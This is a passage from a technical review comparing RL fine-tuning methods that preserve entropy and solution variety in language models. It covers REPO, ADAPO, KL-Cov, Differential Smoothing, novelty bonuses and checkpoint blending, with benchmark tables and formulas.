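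The rounding changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when Petrenko and colleagues removed it and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy rose rapidly on a task where it had collapsed. They suggest some of the entropy collapse reported elsewhere is a numerical artefact.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov instead use the covariance rule described earlier to find the updates that lower entropy most. For each token in a batch, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the batch average. The product is large when a likely token has a high advantage or an unlikely token has a low one.

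Clip-Cov picks 0.02% of tokens at random from those with a large product and drops their updates. KL-Cov takes the 0.02% or 0.2% of tokens with the largest products and penalises any change from the policy that generated the batch. That policy changes during training, so KL-Cov, unlike an ordinary KL penalty, doesn't tie the model to its starting policy.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 38.8% with DAPO's higher limit, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, 47.2%, 50.3% and 52.2% with the same methods. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did. Both models were base models with no further training beforehand, so these results are about preserving entropy in a broad policy, not restoring it in a sharp one.

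### Steering entropy towards a target

Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that adjust themselves during training. REPO changes each token's advantage according to how likely the token was. In the version they tested most, REPO-R, the new advantage is

$$A' = A\,(1 - \zeta \ln \pi) \ \text{ if } A > 0, \qquad A' = A\,(1 + \zeta \ln \pi) \ \text{ if } A < 0$$

With $\zeta = 0.05$, a token with a probability of 1% gets 23% more credit in a successful response and 23% less blame in a failed one, while a token with a probability of 90% is almost unaffected. Another version, REPO-D, is mathematically the same as an entropy bonus but uses less memory because it needs only the probability of the sampled token.

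The second method, ADAPO, is DAPO with an upper clipping limit that moves between 20% and 32%. Both methods use the policy's entropy in the first iteration as the target. When entropy falls below the target, REPO doubles $\zeta$ and ADAPO multiplies its limit by 1.05. Both reverse the change when entropy is too high.

With that target, if SFT has already cut a model's entropy from 0.4 to 0.1 nats, the controller will regulate it toward 0.1. This prevents further loss, but the controller won't push entropy back up unless the developer sets a higher target by hand.

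Petrenko and colleagues tested the methods on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. The table gives average success over three runs on the benchmark's normal and harder ("challenge") tasks. The entropy-bonus runs use the same adaptive controller as REPO. RLOO makes one update per batch and has no entropy control.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, normal | Qwen3-8B, challenge | Qwen3-32B, normal | Qwen3-32B, challenge | Change in entropy (32B) |
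|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | 21% | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 48% | 26% | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49% | 25% | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 51% | 28% | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% | 30% | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| RLOO | 53% | 32% | 77% | 61% | −36% |

Every method that kept more entropy than GRPO also beat it. But RLOO matched or nearly matched ADAPO in every column, even though the larger model lost over a third of its entropy under RLOO. Reusing each batch for several updates seems to cause much of the damage that entropy control repairs. Petrenko and colleagues still see a use for entropy control, because reusing batches lets sampling and training run in parallel, which is faster.

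The advantage disappeared on the AIME mathematics competition. For Qwen3-8B, all the methods finished within about four points. For Qwen3-32B, GRPO scored 51% on the 2024 problems, REPO-R 49%, ADAPO 46% and DAPO 43%. DAPO's entropy was six times its starting level. Petrenko and colleagues think Qwen3's earlier training had optimised it heavily for this kind of problem, which would leave little to gain from exploration. The AppWorld tasks were less familiar to the Qwen3 models, which started with success rates below 10%.

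### Does preserved entropy help with a new task?

Petrenko and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in which an earlier round of RL produced the starting policy. They trained Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, then trained the best checkpoint on AppWorld, and repeated the experiment with the tasks in the opposite order. In both orders, the models trained with GRPO did worse on the second task than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R, which had more entropy when the second task began. The results are averages over three runs.

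This is more direct evidence than most that a sharpened starting policy limits later learning, because the models came from the same base and had trained on the same tasks. But each model seems to have kept its own algorithm in the second stage, and GRPO also did worse than DAPO and REPO-R on AppWorld when all three started from the base model. Part of the gap could come from using GRPO on the second task. Training all the checkpoints with the same second-stage algorithm would show whether it does.

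### Treating right and wrong answers differently

An entropy bonus encourages varied mistakes as well as varied solutions. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, found that the balance between the two depends on how many solutions a problem has. They measured how a bonus changed pass@8 in four tasks.

| Task | Average number of distinct correct solutions | Change in pass@8 with an entropy bonus |
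|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks is a small sample, but the losses are notable because pass@8 should benefit from variety. Where good answers are scarce, the errors caused by extra randomness apparently outweighed the new solutions it produced.

Differential Smoothing applies the bonus only to correct responses. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of a whole response, the method adds $-\gamma_p \ln \pi(y)$ to the advantage of a correct response and $+\gamma_n \ln \pi(y)$ to that of a wrong one. In Countdown, Gai and colleagues used $\gamma_p = 0.03$ and $\gamma_n = 0.01$. With these values, a correct response with a log-probability of −10 gets a bonus of 0.3, and a rarer one at −40 gets 1.2. Wrong responses with the same log-probabilities get extra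 penalties of 0.1 and 0.4.

The theory shows how this could undo sharpening. Suppose the bonus uses the starting policy's probabilities and training includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. At the optimum, the probability of each correct response is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)^{\,1-\gamma_p/\beta}$$

With $\gamma_p = \beta/2$, the optimum takes the square root of the starting policy's odds between correct responses. If two correct responses had odds of 6 to 1 and sharpening squared the odds to 36 to 1, the optimum would restore 6 to 1. With $\gamma_p = \beta$, all correct responses would become equally likely. Like other optima, this assumes that training can sample all these responses. In practice, Gai and colleagues use the current policy's probabilities because this makes training more stable.

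They also state a theorem that Differential Smoothing beats an entropy bonus on both accuracy and variety while staying equally close to the starting policy. The paper defines lower values as more varied, so the printed inequality for variety is backwards, probably because of a misprint.

In experiments on mathematics, Differential Smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. Gai and colleagues also compared trained models with their base model at up to 8,192 attempts. The GRPO model lost its lead over the base model between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts. At 8,192 it was 3.8 points behind, while the model trained with Differential Smoothing was still 1.6 points ahead. In this comparison, Differential Smoothing did no better than GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts, so its benefit came at lower and higher numbers of attempts.

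The treatment of wrong answers could hurt a policy sharpened around a mistake, because the extra penalty is smallest for the most likely wrong response, which is the one training most needs to suppress.

### Rewarding success over several attempts, or unusual answers

Another approach is to train directly for pass@k. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k rises with $p$ at a rate of

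$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

A small increase in the policy's success rate on a problem raises pass@1 by the same amount, but raises pass@4 by 2.9 times that amount when the policy solves the problem 10% of the time, 0.5 times at 50% and 0.004 times at 90%. Training for pass@4 therefore shifts effort from problems the policy usually solves to problems it seldom solves. When Gai and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind, pass@64 on mathematics rose slightly, pass@1 fell, and training on Countdown collapsed. The objective also does not help on a problem where every sampled response fails.

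Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, reward unusual final answers instead, which does provide a signal on such problems. Counting distinct solutions is impractical, but mathematics problems attract few distinct final answers. Even with a large sampling budget, the base models in their experiments produced fewer than 50 per problem on average. If training has already seen answer $a$ to problem $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

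$$b = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

This version helped the models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it rewarded too many visits to wrong answers. They got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer that has appeared fewer than four times and negative for one that has appeared more than four times. The policy then becomes less likely to give a repeated wrong answer, even if the whole group fails, but it does not move towards any particular alternative. The method resembles the earlier experiment in which penalising all-failed groups raised pass@256.

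A model could exploit such a bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing a random number at the end. To prevent this, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so training can change only the reasoning that leads to the answer.

Another variant penalises answers that repeat within the current batch. According to Song and colleagues, the historical count helps the model discover answers during training, while the batch penalty keeps the finished model's answers varied. Both variants beat GRPO at nearly every $k$ from 1 to 32 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs. Neither protects different methods of reaching the same correct answer, because both count those methods as identical.

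### Blending in an earlier checkpoint

After RL, a developer who kept earlier checkpoints can use them to recover some range. Zhou and Li took the Countdown model from step 275 of their PPO run, which could still complete many solutions that it no longer started. They replaced the weights in layers 20 to 28 with a weighted average of their values at steps 275 and 50. They chose the settings on 50 puzzles and tested the result on 100 others, with 64 attempts per puzzle.

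| Change to the step-275 model | Pass@1 | Coverage of valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Forced alternative first operation | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Higher sampling temperature | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Averaging token scores with step 50 while reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Blending layers 20–28 with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the attempts from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

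The reported 37% relative gain in coverage is correct, and amounts to a rise of 4.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 6.9). The rise in pass@1 could be chance, since its interval runs from −0.9 to 6.5 points, but there is no sign of a loss. The step-50 model's coverage of 33.7% isn't directly comparable, because it came from more attempts per puzzle, but the blend clearly recovered only a small part of the coverage that RL had removed.

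Splitting the attempts between the two checkpoints recovered more coverage but greatly reduced accuracy, because the step-50 model is right only about 5% of the time. Blending avoids that loss, perhaps because it restores some of the earlier model's openings while keeping the later model's skill at finishing. The evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model on one puzzle, and Zhou and Li measured only the blended model's own answers. It is not yet known whether the blended model would be a better starting point for another round of RL.

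Zhou and Li also tried dividing the attempts evenly among the openings that could lead to a solution. At step 275, this raised coverage by 7.7 points over ordinary resampling with the same token budget. At step 50, when the model still varied its openings, it made no significant difference. This method doesn't change the weights, but a solver had to supply the list of workable openings.

### A sharp checkpoint that resisted rescue

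Most of these experiments try to keep a reasonably broad policy from narrowing. Aphale and Liu tried the harder task of rescuing their 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, but neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing worked.

If the KL penalty's reference was the starting checkpoint, as it usually is, the penalty kept the policy close to the narrow distribution it needed to leave.

Label smoothing, the softened-target SFT mentioned earlier, moves a little of the target probability from the observed token to the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, spreading 1% this way produces a target with about 0.17 nats of entropy at every position. A model that matched this target would pass an entropy screen before RL, but 87% of its 200-token responses would contain at least one random token, and it would have no more ways of solving the problem than before.

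### What each remedy raises

Few of these studies measure the same kind of range. The table compares blending with the final RL checkpoint, and each other remedy with either ordinary SFT or GRPO. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the smaller model and the second is for the larger.

| Remedy | Reported effect on variety | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SED-SFT | Less overlap in wording between responses | +2.1 and +1.2 points |
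| PriFT-mass | Pass@16 up 5.7 and down 2.7 points | +6.7 and +5.0 |
| EKSFT | Pass@32 up 5.6 points on both models | +1.6 and +2.8 |
| KL-Cov | Token entropy over ten times as high | +2.0 and +6.4 |
| ADAPO, on normal AppWorld tasks | Token entropy kept or increased | +7 and +11 |
| Differential Smoothing | Pass@64 up 0.5 to 6.7 points | +0.2 to +2.9 |
| Blending with an earlier checkpoint | Coverage of valid solutions up 4.1 points | +2.6, possibly chance |

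Only the last row counts distinct solutions. The gains from KL-Cov and ADAPO show that controlling token entropy can improve accuracy, but not that the models used more methods. PriFT-mass raised accuracy on Qwen3-8B while lowering pass@16, so a better final score doesn't imply a wider range.

The remedies also differ in whether they can add a solution that the starting policy almost never samples. DAPO's clipping, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, REPO and Differential Smoothing all change how training treats responses after the policy has produced them. In the three-strategy example, 84% of the sharpened policy's groups of eight don't contain the best strategy. At $\zeta = 0.05$, REPO-R would give that strategy about 19% more credit when it appeared, but would have no direct effect on it in the other groups.

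An entropy bonus or a penalty on repeated failures can raise the chance of sampling something new, but it spreads probability to alternatives whether or not they are good. PriFT and SED-SFT act earlier, helping the model keep alternatives that SFT might otherwise remove. Blending the model with an earlier checkpoint can restore only what that checkpoint could do.

The most direct way to add a missing solution is to train on examples from outside the policy. This worked in Countdown, where models trained on several solutions per problem, and in the teacher-guided curricula described earlier, which added solutions to problems that the starting models had never solved. If too much SFT caused the sharpness, a developer who kept earlier checkpoints may not need to restore the lost range, and can start RL from the checkpoint with the best held-out loss or pass@64.
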